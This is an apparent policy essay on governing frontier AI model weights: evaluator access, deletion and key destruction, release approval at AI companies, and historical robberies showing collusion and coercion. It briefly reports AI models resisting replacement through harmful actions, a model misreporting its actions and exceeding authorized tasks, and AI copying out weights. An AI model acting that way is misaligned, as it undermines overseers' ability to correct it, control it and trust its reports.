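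Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels of access to a model:

- With black-box access, evaluators send questions and read the answers.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.
- White-box access lets evaluators examine the model's internal calculations in full and train it further.

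Deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous capability. An evaluator can use some grey-box and white-box tools through an interface without ever receiving the weights, an arrangement that Charnock and colleagues call structured access. For example, the evaluator could request the model's internal activity on a certain question, and the developer's servers would run the model and return only the numbers recording that activity.

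A developer can combine the interface with what Hurel and colleagues call a no-export environment, where evaluators work on the developer's systems and can't take data away. They also recommend limiting access to the agreed evaluation and recording sessions for review. Their proposals draw on 39 experts, and Google supported the project. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft as high when evaluators can read the model's internals and medium when they can only ask it questions. An evaluator who can only ask questions but sees word probabilities may still be able to work out the model's size and parts of its design, though that is far less than a copy would reveal.

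This is an easier decision for the approvers than an export. It matches the sample table's row for temporary access inside the protected environment, which requires one approver and an egress limit. If the evaluator turns out to be dishonest, the developer can close the account and keep the weights.

Secure enclaves, sealed environments that let evaluators run tests without seeing the weights, could offer deeper access. Charnock and colleagues think enclaves probably have to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate before developers can rely on them at scale. Enclaves also currently require all parties to be online at the same time, which is awkward when time is short. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. For work that an interface can't support, a developer can bring evaluators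 to a supervised room on its own premises, as companies in other industries do with auditors who need to read sensitive documents.

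## Approving deletion

After a few transfers, a developer will have copies of the weights it no longer needs, and someone will ask to delete them. The developer may then destroy weights it meant to keep, or leave behind a copy it believes it has destroyed. A high quorum and a long delay protect weights worth keeping, because the loss would be permanent. They don't help with leftover copies, because approvers can't vote to delete a copy that nobody has recorded, so the developer also needs a complete inventory.

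NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue behind the SL5 draft, has a control for each problem. CP-9(7) requires dual authorization for deleting or destroying backups the organization lists. MP-6(7) requires it for sanitizing storage media, which means removing information so that nobody can retrieve or reconstruct it. Under both controls, two qualified people carry out the task, and both must be able to judge whether it follows the organization's policies. A manager who only approves the task remotely probably wouldn't count. MP-6(7) also guards against "false claims of having performed" the work, such as a technician taking a drive home and reporting that he wiped it.

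Version 0.1 of the SL5 draft includes neither control, although Thiergart and colleagues name availability as a security goal alongside confidentiality and integrity. The draft is partial, so a later version may add them.

### Code Spaces

Code Spaces, a company that stored programmers' source code, went out of business in June 2014 after an intruder deleted most of its data. *Code Spaces destroyed in wake of extortion demand* (Dissent, 2014) reproduces the company's closing notice. On 17 June attackers flooded the company's servers with traffic. The company then found that an intruder had got into the control panel of its Amazon cloud account and left messages asking it to write to a Hotmail address. The intruder wanted a large fee to end the flood.

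Staff changed the panel's passwords, but the intruder had already created several spare logins. When he saw them trying to lock him out, he began deleting things at random. By the time they regained control, he had deleted every disk snapshot, storage bucket and machine image, as well as some live disks and several machines. The episode lasted 12 hours. Customers could still export some of their code, but none of its backups survived. The lost backups included what the company called offsite backups, which the intruder was evidently able to reach. The company expected that it could not recover from the cost of repairs and refunds and the damage to its credibility.

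A quorum could have stopped these deletions, but only if the intruder couldn't supply the approvals himself. He could create logins, so if any login in the account had counted as an approver, he could have approved his own requests. He would have had much more trouble if the approvers had belonged to a separate organization and signed with hardware keys. The company noted that he never got into the machines because he didn't have its private keys, but the panel let him delete the machines from outside.

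The staff's response also prompted the deletions. The staff would have been safer if they could have frozen all deletion before changing any passwords. This is another reason to let one person on duty stop an operation without a vote.

### UniSuper

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, lost a large part of its computing systems in May 2024, although nobody had asked to delete them. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) reports that Google deleted one of the fund's "private clouds", a set of dedicated machines that ran its applications, but not the fund's Google account.

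Google's operators had set up this private cloud in early 2023 with an internal tool and left one field blank. The system filled in a default term of one year, which nobody knew about, and deleted the private cloud when the term ended. It sent no warning because it notified customers only of deletions they had requested. Staff from both organizations worked around the clock for several days to restore everything.

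UniSuper and Google gave slightly different accounts of the damage. In a joint statement with Google on 8 May, UniSuper (2024) said that the fund kept duplicates in two geographies and that the deletion had affected both. It also said that backups at another provider had limited the data loss. Google later reported in its review that the damage was confined to two zones of a single region, and that backups in its own storage service there had survived and helped with the recovery. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) claimed that the fund would have lost all its data at Google without the outside backup, which doesn't fit Google's review. Google isn't a neutral source on its own mistake, but UniSuper links to the review as a clarification. In both accounts, the duplicates inside the private cloud were lost with it, while separately managed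 backups survived.

Requiring a quorum for deletion requests would not have helped, because nobody requested the deletion. A second reviewer probably wouldn't have caught the blank field in 2023 either, since Google's operators had followed its internal procedures and everyone thought an empty field was harmless. To catch this kind of error, the storage system has to check for approval immediately before erasing protected data, whatever triggered the deletion. If it finds no approval, it should keep the data and alert someone.

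A provider can also cut off a customer without deleting anything. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that Google took Railway, a cloud infrastructure company, offline on 20 May 2026 by blocking its account. A developer that wants to be sure of keeping a model should therefore store at least one copy outside its main provider.

### A deletion procedure

The following procedure covers both a spare copy and a last copy. Only the quorum and the waiting time differ.

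1. **Find every copy.** Staff list checkpoints, compressed and fine-tuned versions, backups, snapshots, offline drives, partners' copies and anything in a restore vault. A registry of hashes finds only exact duplicates, so staff also have to trace which files came from the model and look for large files that nobody can explain. NIST warns that virtual machines are hard to inventory because the network can't see them when they are not in use, and the same is true of a drive in a cupboard.
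2. **Check duties to keep it.** A lawsuit or an investigation may oblige the company to preserve a model as evidence. Contracts and public promises may also cover it. NIST's control MP-6(1) includes a check against the organization's retention rules before anyone wipes the media.
3. **Approve.** The request names the exact copies and how many will remain. Before the vote, someone decrypts one of the remaining copies and compares its hash with the registry, since a backup that nobody can open is useless. The sample table gives the quorums for a spare copy and for the last one.
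4. **Disable access.** An administrator suspends the decryption key or removes all permission to read the files. Both are reversible.
5. **Wait.** For a last copy, the wait is 30 days. Failed attempts to open the files during that time reveal programs that still depend on them. For a spare copy on an insecure server, there should be no wait.
6. **Destroy.** One person erases the copy while another watches, then checks the result with a different tool.
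7. **Record the evidence.** NIST's list includes who approved the work, who did it and who verified it, which files were on the media, the method, and the date and time. The log needs protection too. NIST has another control, AU-9(5), that requires dual authorization for moving or deleting audit records.

Deletion is hardest to verify for copies that partners hold. The developer can ask partners for the same evidence, but it usually has to trust that their inventory was complete.

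### Waiting periods and storage locks

Cloud providers can enforce some of these delays. When a customer asks AWS's key service to delete a key, the service disables the key and waits 7 to 30 days before destroying it. An administrator can cancel the deletion during that time. Microsoft's Azure Key Vault can hold a deleted key for 7 to 90 days, and a setting called purge protection prevents anyone from erasing it sooner. These delays help only if someone notices the request, so the service should alert people outside the team that made the request.

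Storage locks can protect files even from a corrupt quorum. In the compliance mode of Amazon's S3 Object Lock, nobody can delete a locked file or shorten its retention period, not even the account's root user, although someone could still destroy the files by closing the entire AWS account. The weaker governance mode lets users with a special permission override the lock. A compliance lock could have saved Code Spaces' backups if the feature had existed in 2014. It would be less certain to help against a provider's own mistake, because the provider's software enforces the lock.

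A lock on encrypted weights doesn't protect their key, so a single administrator who can destroy the key can make a locked model unreadable without touching the files. The key therefore needs at least as much protection against deletion as the files do. Destroying the key can also be useful, because it gives the developer a way to get rid of a locked copy that has become dangerous.

### Erasure by destroying the key

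Destroying the only key makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including backups that staff have forgotten. NIST calls this cryptographic erase. It is especially useful for solid-state drives, which NIST says ordinary wiping may not fully erase. It can also be disastrous if someone wanted to keep one of those copies, so destroying a shared key needs the same quorum as deleting the last copy, even if many encrypted files remain.

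Key wrapping complicates deleting weights by destroying their keys. The wrapped data key is stored next to the encrypted weights, so each backup probably contains a copy of it. If the developer deletes one copy, the wrapping key can still decrypt the others. The developer has to destroy the wrapping key instead, which makes every model it protects unreadable. Each model therefore needs its own wrapping key from the start, and a developer that wants to erase single copies of a model this way needs a separate wrapping key for each copy.

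Cryptographic erase fails if a decrypted copy exists anywhere, such as in an inference server's memory or on a researcher's drive. It also fails if another copy of the key exists, for example because someone backed up the HSM or saved the data key during an earlier transfer. BitRaser's *NIST 800-88 R2 Media Sanitization Guidelines*, a vendor's summary of the current U.S. guidance, stresses that organizations must also destroy wrapping keys and the derivation keys from which software can calculate other keys.

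Splitting the key makes deleting it more work. To erase a 3-of-7 key, the developer has to destroy five shares, and a holder who secretly copied one of those five can still bring the total back to three, enough to recover the key.

NIST (2025) revised its guidance to clarify when relying on externally managed keys is "potentially acceptable". Caution is reasonable because a developer that rents a cloud key service can't inspect the provider's equipment for other copies of the key. If the model is valuable enough, the developer should keep the wrapping key in a hardware security module that it can physically destroy.

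### Evidence that a key is gone

Nobody can directly observe that a secret no longer exists anywhere, but witnesses can watch the developer destroy the devices that held the key. The root key ceremonies provide a model. According to its list of ceremonies, IANA wiped two HSMs at each site in 2016, tested destruction on one of them in February 2018, and destroyed all four in 2019. The agendas for May and August 2019 also include deleting a root key, which took two ceremonies because each site had its own copy. By August 2022 IANA had destroyed eight HSMs.

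The order is sensible because, once the devices were wiped, their destruction could wait until IANA had tried out the method. A developer could do the same with an HSM that held a model's wrapping key and any drives that held decrypted weights. The developer should match the serial numbers to the inventory, film the work and have an outside auditor sign the record.

The film shows that the device is gone, but someone could have exported the key years earlier, so the developer also needs a complete record of the key's use since its creation. If that record has a gap, the developer should treat the erasure as unproven and keep looking for copies.

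### Promises to keep weights

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists (*Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*). Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

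Anthropic gave four reasons for preserving the weights of retired models. Researchers can still learn from old models, and some users value particular ones. In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, so Anthropic hopes that preservation will make retirement less threatening to them. Most speculatively, models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

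Preserving weights costs much less than keeping a model in service, because serving costs grow roughly in proportion to the number of models served. Anthropic nevertheless kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it on 5 January 2026, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The weights must therefore still be on inference servers, where they are harder to protect than in offline storage.

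The promise does not cover intermediate checkpoints or unreleased models that see little internal use. It also leaves open who would control the weights if the company failed. A liquidator might see them mainly as an asset to sell.

In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom accepts that the case for the policy is considerable but argues that Anthropic shouldn't have committed to it. Developers often discover new capabilities months after release. If a model turned out to be extremely dangerous, for example because it could design biological weapons, keeping its weights could be reckless because an outsider might steal them or an AI system might copy them out. He also thinks a developer should never have deployed a model that it has to placate in this way.

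A reader of Haggstrom's essay suggested keeping a dangerous model offline for a limited time so safety researchers could study it, then deleting it. This seems a good compromise, but Anthropic's commitment contains no exception for dangerous models. A developer making a similar promise could allow such a deletion if the quorum includes an outsider, who would have less reason to call a model dangerous just because it embarrassed the company.

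For most models, the practical question is how many copies to keep. Suppose, for illustration, that each year every copy has a 0.1 percent chance of being stolen and a 2 percent chance of being lost, that these events are independent, and that the developer replaces any lost copy at the end of the year. With $n$ copies over 30 years, the chance of at least one theft is $1 - 0.999^{30n}$, and the chance of losing every copy in the same year at least once is $1 - (1 - 0.02^n)^{30}$.

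| Copies | Chance of a theft in 30 years | Chance of losing the model in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 45% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 8.6% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 26% | Practically zero |

The second copy is clearly worth having and the third may be, but further copies mostly give thieves more chances. Losses may also not be independent, since UniSuper's experience shows that several copies under one provider's control can disappear together. Improving storage helps more than changing the number of copies. If encryption and offline storage cut the yearly chance of a usable theft to 0.01 percent per copy, three copies would carry a 30-year risk of 0.9 percent, less than a third of the risk from one ordinary copy. The keys would then have to last as long as the weights, so the developer must also test each year that it can still assemble the keys.

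## Approving a release

Publishing a model's weights is as final as deleting the last copy, and one wrong setting can publish them. In a release, somebody decides that the public may have the model, and somebody then uploads the files or opens access to a server. AI companies have published a good deal about the first step but very little about the second. A committee's vote against a release doesn't protect the weights if one engineer can still switch the storage folder from private to public. Requiring several engineers to approve that change isn't enough by itself, because they could still mistakenly publish a version that the committee hadn't approved.

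### Publishing weights and serving a model

A developer can publish the weights for anyone to download, or it can keep them on its own servers and let customers use the model through an app or a programming interface. If a model it hosts turns out to be dangerous, the developer can switch it off, add filters or limit who may use it, but it can't do any of this to copies that others have downloaded.

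OpenAI used this flexibility with its model GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026 it slowed the release because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the plan in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a group of testers would get the advanced cybersecurity functions first, and other users would get more limited access. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't give users different levels of access in this way.

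A developer can also deactivate a model it has never released. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did this to a model that had played a key role in a July attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

A committee that meets only before public launches will miss models used only internally. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to its developer. They expect the most advanced systems to be used internally first, and recommend a dedicated board and team to oversee this use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on reviewing models before internal deployment. Such reviews matter for weight security too, because internal use puts the weights on more servers, within reach of more staff and AI agents.

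### Who decides at each company

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, jointly give final approval to the company's Risk Reports and to any deployment plans that depend on them. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that appoints some of the directors. The board and the Trust have to approve a report themselves only if a major role in the case for going ahead is played by "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other developers' models already pose.

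The arrangement is a two-person rule for decisions. The officer is a member of staff, and the chief executive can order both approvers to sign, which is a familiar problem with such rules. The policy's governance section does not specify who appoints the officer, and the approval procedure does not specify what happens if the two approvers disagree.

Other parts of the policy make a bad decision harder to hide. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Reports, and staff can report violations to more than one person, including a board member if the complaint is about the officer. The two can't loosen the policy by themselves, because the board must approve any change after consulting the Trust.

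At OpenAI, one executive can overrule the specialists who advise on a release. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. An appendix defines "leadership" as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The advisory group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

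The check on the chief executive is therefore the board's Safety and Security Committee. Peters reported in The Verge in 2024 that the committee could delay a launch over safety concerns. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left it that September, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, became its chair, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. The article also notes that OpenAI's updated framework did not name the advisory group's members. The committee's part-time directors can stop a launch only if somebody tells them about the problem in time, and outsiders cannot easily judge whether the advisory group's unnamed employees would.

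OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties, rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk is too high. It also lists multi-party approval among the protections for unreleased weights, but does not link that approval to the deployment rule. OpenAI presents material changes to the framework to the board committee "for oversight" and publishes them within 30 days of making them. Management could therefore relax a rule shortly before a launch and announce the change afterwards.

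OpenAI's procedure may soon change. In August 2026 the company was preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It had also dissolved its Preparedness team and given its duties to other groups, according to a machine-written OECD summary, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

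Google DeepMind and Meta have given less detail about the people involved. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework require a corporate governance body to find the safety case adequate before the general release of a model that has reached a critical capability level. Meta's February 2025 framework, written when the company published the weights of its main models, left the decision to a leadership team that could approve the release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Neither company said how many votes approval requires, so outsiders can't tell whether one executive could decide alone, which matters more when the weights are published.

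### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The company had planned to launch the model in October. In some internal tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The original report did not specify which ones, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

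Jain gave the reasons, but the coverage doesn't identify who made the decision. The advisory group may have recommended against the release, or management may have decided before anyone asked the group. The board committee may also have been involved. Under the Preparedness Framework, the final decision belonged to the chief executive or a designee, subject to the board.

So OpenAI was willing to give up a planned launch on safety grounds a day before its annual developer conference, but this doesn't show whether anyone could have stopped a chief executive who wanted to go ahead. The company also had other products to sell. It had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to its range the week before and said more models were coming, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

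The weights of a shelved model need the same protection as before for as long as they exist. An employee who disagrees with the decision to shelve the model might try to publish them. The model registry should therefore mark the files as rejected, and the publishing system should block them until a new decision approves their release.

### Approvers from outside the company

Nearly everyone with a vote in these procedures works for the company or sits on its board, so they share an interest in launching. Because that interest can sway all of them at once, a large quorum is a weaker check than it looks. A stock market listing would strengthen that interest. OpenAI was preparing one in August 2026, according to the OECD summary, and Anthropic was preparing one in November, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

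Outsiders got a formal role in September 2026, when President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Each company promises internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. An auditor could find that a company's tests work well but have no say over whether the company releases a model that failed them. The accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business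 Standard's *US AI accord*. Companies therefore appear to choose their own auditors and methods.

Some of the rules are binding. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to meet this requirement. This gives some legal force to its promise not to deploy a model that is too risky, although OpenAI itself judges what is too risky. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses the California law in a separate document, so the state probably can't enforce the two-person approval. In the European Union, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model and can fine it for refusing, but thousands of people may already have downloaded published weights by then.

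A true outside veto exists so far only as a proposal. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlines a law that would require testing and auditing. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models under the plan, and regulators could block a commercial release, or even internal training and use, if they found the risks unacceptable.

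In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that a leaked Anthropic draft bill seemed to make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a deployment. If a law sets the standard of proof too high, a regulator may almost never be able to use its veto, so the standard deserves as much attention as the veto.

The best argument for an outside veto comes from Anthropic's change of policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The 2026 policy drops that unconditional promise, on the grounds that a developer that pauses alone may leave the lead to less careful ones. A veto that covered every developer would remove most of that risk.

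An outside approver would have to be independent of the company. The outsiders who review Anthropic's Risk Reports can't have a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with someone there, and the Trust must approve the choice of reviewers. The company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, but they can't stop a release. The same selection rules would suit an outsider with the power to stop one.

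One objection to requiring official approval is the delay. Amodei called a six-week postponement substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But if testing is rushed to avoid delay, a veto would be little better than a guess. Political pressure is harder to fix. An official who can block a launch can demand unrelated favors in return for approval, or approve a model without proper scrutiny because its developer has friends in government. If one office approves every model, whoever controls that office controls what the whole industry may publish. Large companies can also afford testing more easily than a small group that publishes open weights.

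The balance depends on the kind of release. Suppose that a fraction $h$ of proposed releases would cause serious harm $L$. An outside reviewer stops a share $c$ of these and wrongly blocks a share $f$ of the good releases, each of which is worth $B$. Every review also costs $D$ in delay. The veto is worth having if

$$h\,c\,L > (1-h)\,f\,B + D$$

With illustrative values of 2 percent for $h$, 50 percent for $c$ and 5 percent for $f$, the harm would have to exceed about $4.9B + 100D$. Political pressure would lower $c$ or raise $f$, and nobody has good estimates of either.

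Published weights are more likely to pass this test, because nobody can limit $L$ once the files are public. The developer of a served model can stop the harm early, so a regulator with the power to order a shutdown might achieve most of what a veto would, with less delay. An outside veto therefore makes most sense for publishing the weights of highly capable models. The outsider should be able to block a release but should never be able to publish the files alone.

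### From the vote to the upload

A signed manifest can tie the decision to the files. The procedure below is illustrative, like the sample quorums.

1. The evaluation team tests one fixed set of files. The approval system hashes them, and the safety reports include the hashes so that everyone can see which version the tests covered. If the developer trains the model further or compresses it, the new files need their own manifest and enough testing to show that the results still hold.
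2. The release manager prepares the manifest. It lists every file with its hash, the model's name, the destination and the earliest release date. For a served model it also lists the filters and usage limits, because a decision that relied on them no longer holds if someone turns them off.
3. The people with authority over the release sign the manifest's hash with their own hardware keys. At Anthropic these would be the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Minutes of a meeting aren't a substitute, since whoever writes them up could change the outcome. If an outsider has a veto, the outsider signs too.
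4. For published weights, the system announces the release to a wider group and waits a week. An objection sends it to a larger quorum.
5. Three of seven release approvers use their shares of a publishing key to sign the manifest. They check the hashes and the earlier signatures, and leave the question of whether the release is wise to the people who decided it.
6. A publishing program checks all the signatures, obtains the data key for the listed files only, and uploads them to a hidden page on the public site. No employee has the password for uploading.
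7. A separate machine downloads the hidden files and compares their hashes with the manifest. If they match, the program makes the page public. Someone outside the release team then downloads the public copy over an ordinary internet connection and checks it again.

Threshold cryptography suits the publishing key because the quorum only has to produce a signature. Downloaders can use the signature to check that the files are official, but it can't stop an engineer from posting unsigned files, which would run just as well. Preventing that still depends on the controls over the data key and any decrypted weights.

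The comparison on the hidden page is meant to catch simple mistakes, such as uploading a "helpful-only" variant from a neighboring folder, while the developer can still correct them. The check after publication is too late for that, but it can reveal that someone has taken over the company's account and swapped the files. Neither check shows whether the approved model is safe. Sending the weights to selected customers before launch would bypass the whole sequence, because an approved recipient can leak them. Previews should therefore go through an interface.

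For a served model, the inference servers can check the manifest's signatures before loading anything. Anthropic (2026) lists related measures on its policy page, in non-binding plans from October 2024, including records of where each software package came from, a ban on unapproved programs on employees' devices, and multi-party authorization for access to weights. Extending such checks to the model files and filters would stop an engineer from quietly putting an untested version into service. The person on duty should still be able to withdraw a model or return to the last approved version without asking anyone.

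## What collusion, coercion, deception and bypass defeat

Valid signatures on a request prove only that someone used enough of the approvers' keys. The approvers may have been dishonest, afraid to refuse, or misled by a false description of the request. A thief who finds another route to the weights needs no signatures. The best-documented examples of these failures involve gold, cash and cryptocurrency.

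### Collusion on the Folkestone train

The English railway that used safes with two locks lost gold worth £12,000 on the night of 15 May 1855. According to British Transport Police, staff in London and Folkestone had keys to the safes, as did the captain of the Channel steamer. James Burgess, the guard who rode with the safes, was not supposed to be able to open them.

Burgess and William Tester, a clerk in the traffic superintendent's office, helped two outsiders rob the train: William Pierce, who had once worked for the railway, and Edward Agar, a professional thief. Much of what we know comes from Agar, who was already serving a life sentence when he testified. The prosecutor told the jury not to believe Agar unless other evidence supported him, according to The Times's reports of the trial, transcribed in *The Great Train Robbery* (Willmore, 2025).

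The thieves copied one key with Tester's help. In 1854 the railway had the maker, Chubb, alter some of the locks, and Tester wrote the letters about the work. When the new keys came back to his office, he took one to Agar. The other key was in a cupboard in an office in Folkestone, and the man responsible for it admitted leaving the office empty perhaps a dozen times.

The thieves may not have needed the second key. Chubb inspected the safes after the robbery and found that the second locks were too corroded for their own keys to open them, apparently from disuse. The railway had therefore come to rely on one key despite its two-key rule, and the keys to the locks still in use had passed through Tester's office. Pedersen blames the loss on poor administration rather than on the locks, but Chubb's testimony suggests that poor administration had also ruined the second locks.

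Several other checks depended on the same few people. Tester kept the guards' duty list and extended Burgess's April turn on the mail train by writing "and May" after his name. The deputy superintendent saw him do it and accepted his explanation because such extensions were not unusual. A second guard was on the train that night but testified that he never saw Burgess between London and Dover. A railway police inspector had warned a booking clerk about Agar months earlier. The clerk went for refreshments with Agar anyway, because Tester was with them and seemed respectable, and afterwards told the inspector that the warning must have been mistaken.

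For weights, the equivalent defense is to draw approvers from separate teams and give them no control over the duty roster, since rotation doesn't help if a dishonest approver can edit the roster. Someone also has to check regularly that the operation fails when any one approval is missing. Otherwise, the system may stop enforcing the second approval without anyone noticing.

The robbery left a trace because the railway and its agents weighed the boxes. The thieves had replaced the gold with lead shot, but one box was 40 pounds lighter at Boulogne than in London. The weights in Paris matched those at Boulogne, so the theft must have happened before Boulogne. Even so, the railway resisted one merchant's claim until December, arguing that the robbery had taken place in France. Police identified the thieves only after Pierce kept money that Agar had meant for his child's mother, and she and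 Agar told the authorities everything. Counting the bytes that leave one site and arrive at another can likewise show where a theft happened, but not necessarily who was responsible.

### Bribes, false employers and planted staff

RAND includes bribery, extortion and planted job candidates among its 38 methods of attack. It listed a method only if there was evidence of a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought a new method was likely to be used, or if several experts described non-public cases. These methods are therefore worth taking seriously, although being listed doesn't show how often anyone tries them on AI companies.

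In 2020 a Russian man offered a Tesla employee $1 million to install malicious software on the company's network. The employee reported the offer, and the FBI arrested the man. When an action needs a quorum, a briber has to take this risk with several people. If half of employees would report an offer (an illustrative figure), a briber who needs three people has a one-in-eight chance of recruiting them without a report. The briber's odds improve if the first recruit can tell him which colleagues are short of money.

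A recruiter can also lie about who wants the information. Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean who pleaded guilty in the United States in 2020 to acting as an agent of Chinese intelligence, had advertised consulting work and paid Americans to write reports, supposedly for clients in Asia. An engineer could believe she was helping a journalist or an outside safety researcher. She might never knowingly work for a foreign government, so screening for foreign sympathies wouldn't identify her. Requiring employees to disclose paid outside work is more likely to help, as is requiring approvers to consider only the reasons written in the request. A private explanation from a trusted colleague should count against the request.

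North Korean workers have used stolen identities to get remote jobs at American companies. In 2025 a court sentenced an Arizona woman to more than eight years in prison for helping them, partly by keeping company laptops in her home so that the workers seemed to be in the United States. More than 300 companies had hired workers through the scheme.

A planted engineer who isn't an approver can only submit requests, so the quorum still protects the weights. But she may become an approver after a few years, or recommend an accomplice for a job. The company should check approvers' identities in person and require a minimum length of service. It should also record who recommended whom, and avoid putting an employee and the person who recommended them on the same request.

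### Coercion at Heathrow and in Belfast

Tony Black, a guard at the Brink's-Mat warehouse, let the robbers in and told them which two other guards to threaten. The two-person rule prevented Black from opening the vault himself, but it also meant that the robbers had only two people to coerce.

World History Encyclopedia's *The Brink's-Mat Robbery* says the gang got into the vault but could not open three safes inside it. One robber then looked at what seemed to be a pile of shoe boxes on the floor. Pedersen writes that the gang left with three tons of gold in 76 boxes. Accounts differ on whether the gold was inside the vault. If it was outside, the two guards' keys never protected most of what the gang took. An AI company would make the same mistake if it put the finished model behind a quorum and left a recent checkpoint in ordinary storage.

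Police soon discovered that Black's sister lived with one of the robbers, and Black confessed within weeks. This family connection was more useful as evidence than the guards' actions, which would have revealed little because a key works the same way whether or not the person turning it is under threat.

At the Northern Bank, the two officials were Chris Ward and his supervisor, Kevin McMullan. On Sunday 19 December 2004, one group of men held Ward's family while another took McMullan's wife away. Both officials went to work on Monday, as the gang had instructed. After their colleagues had gone home, they loaded cash for the gang, which took £26.5 million.

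Other bank staff had two chances to notice. During the day, Ward carried about £1 million out of the building in a bag, apparently as a trial run. That evening, the officials moved trolleys that they told security staff contained rubbish, and the staff let the gang's van in. A check by people who didn't rely on either official's word might have stopped one of these removals. The separate quorum for lifting an egress limit serves this purpose for weights, because a gang that has coerced the export approvers would still have to coerce the network staff.

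Police arrested Ward almost a year later and charged him with taking part. The Irish Times' *Trial for £26.5m robbery collapses* reports that a vital part of the case was the claim that he had helped cause a late change to the staff roster. Prosecutors eventually accepted that the change had been a chance decision by managers and offered no further evidence. The judge found Ward not guilty on all three counts and called the prosecutors' decision "fully justified and proper", according to The Irish Times' *Northern Bank robbery case collapses in Belfast*.

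In 1855 a colleague saw Tester alter the roster and did not suspect anything, and in Belfast an innocent roster change helped put a victim on trial. A log of who changed the roster, when and why would have helped in both cases. An approval log alone cannot distinguish a victim from an accomplice, since both leave the same valid signature.

### Defenses against threats

Keeping the list of approvers secret would hinder a gang, but it is a weak defense. Black knew who the two guards were, and people who submit requests soon learn who answers them. Anyone who audits the list also has to know the names. If the system draws approvers at random, which can also hinder collusion, it is easier to conceal who will have to approve the next request. If it drew three of seven approvers, a gang that controlled five of the seven would control all three drawn only 29 percent of the time. The same limit on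 repeated draws applies here as before.

Spreading approvers across several cities also means that a gang needs more people and that more can go wrong for it. Housing them a few miles apart makes little difference, since the Northern Bank robbers were able to control two homes and hold McMullan's wife at a third location. Asking approvers to vote from a guarded office doesn't prevent coercion either, since Ward and McMullan spent the whole day at work while the gang controlled them through their families.

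A delay is more useful. The gang in Belfast needed control of the families for about a day. If the vault had taken a week to open, relatives, schools and employers would have had time to notice that people were missing. Approvers must not be able to shorten the wait, or a gang will order them to do it. A delay gives less protection against someone who takes no hostages and only threatens to hurt an approver's children later, but it does give the approver several days to tell somebody.

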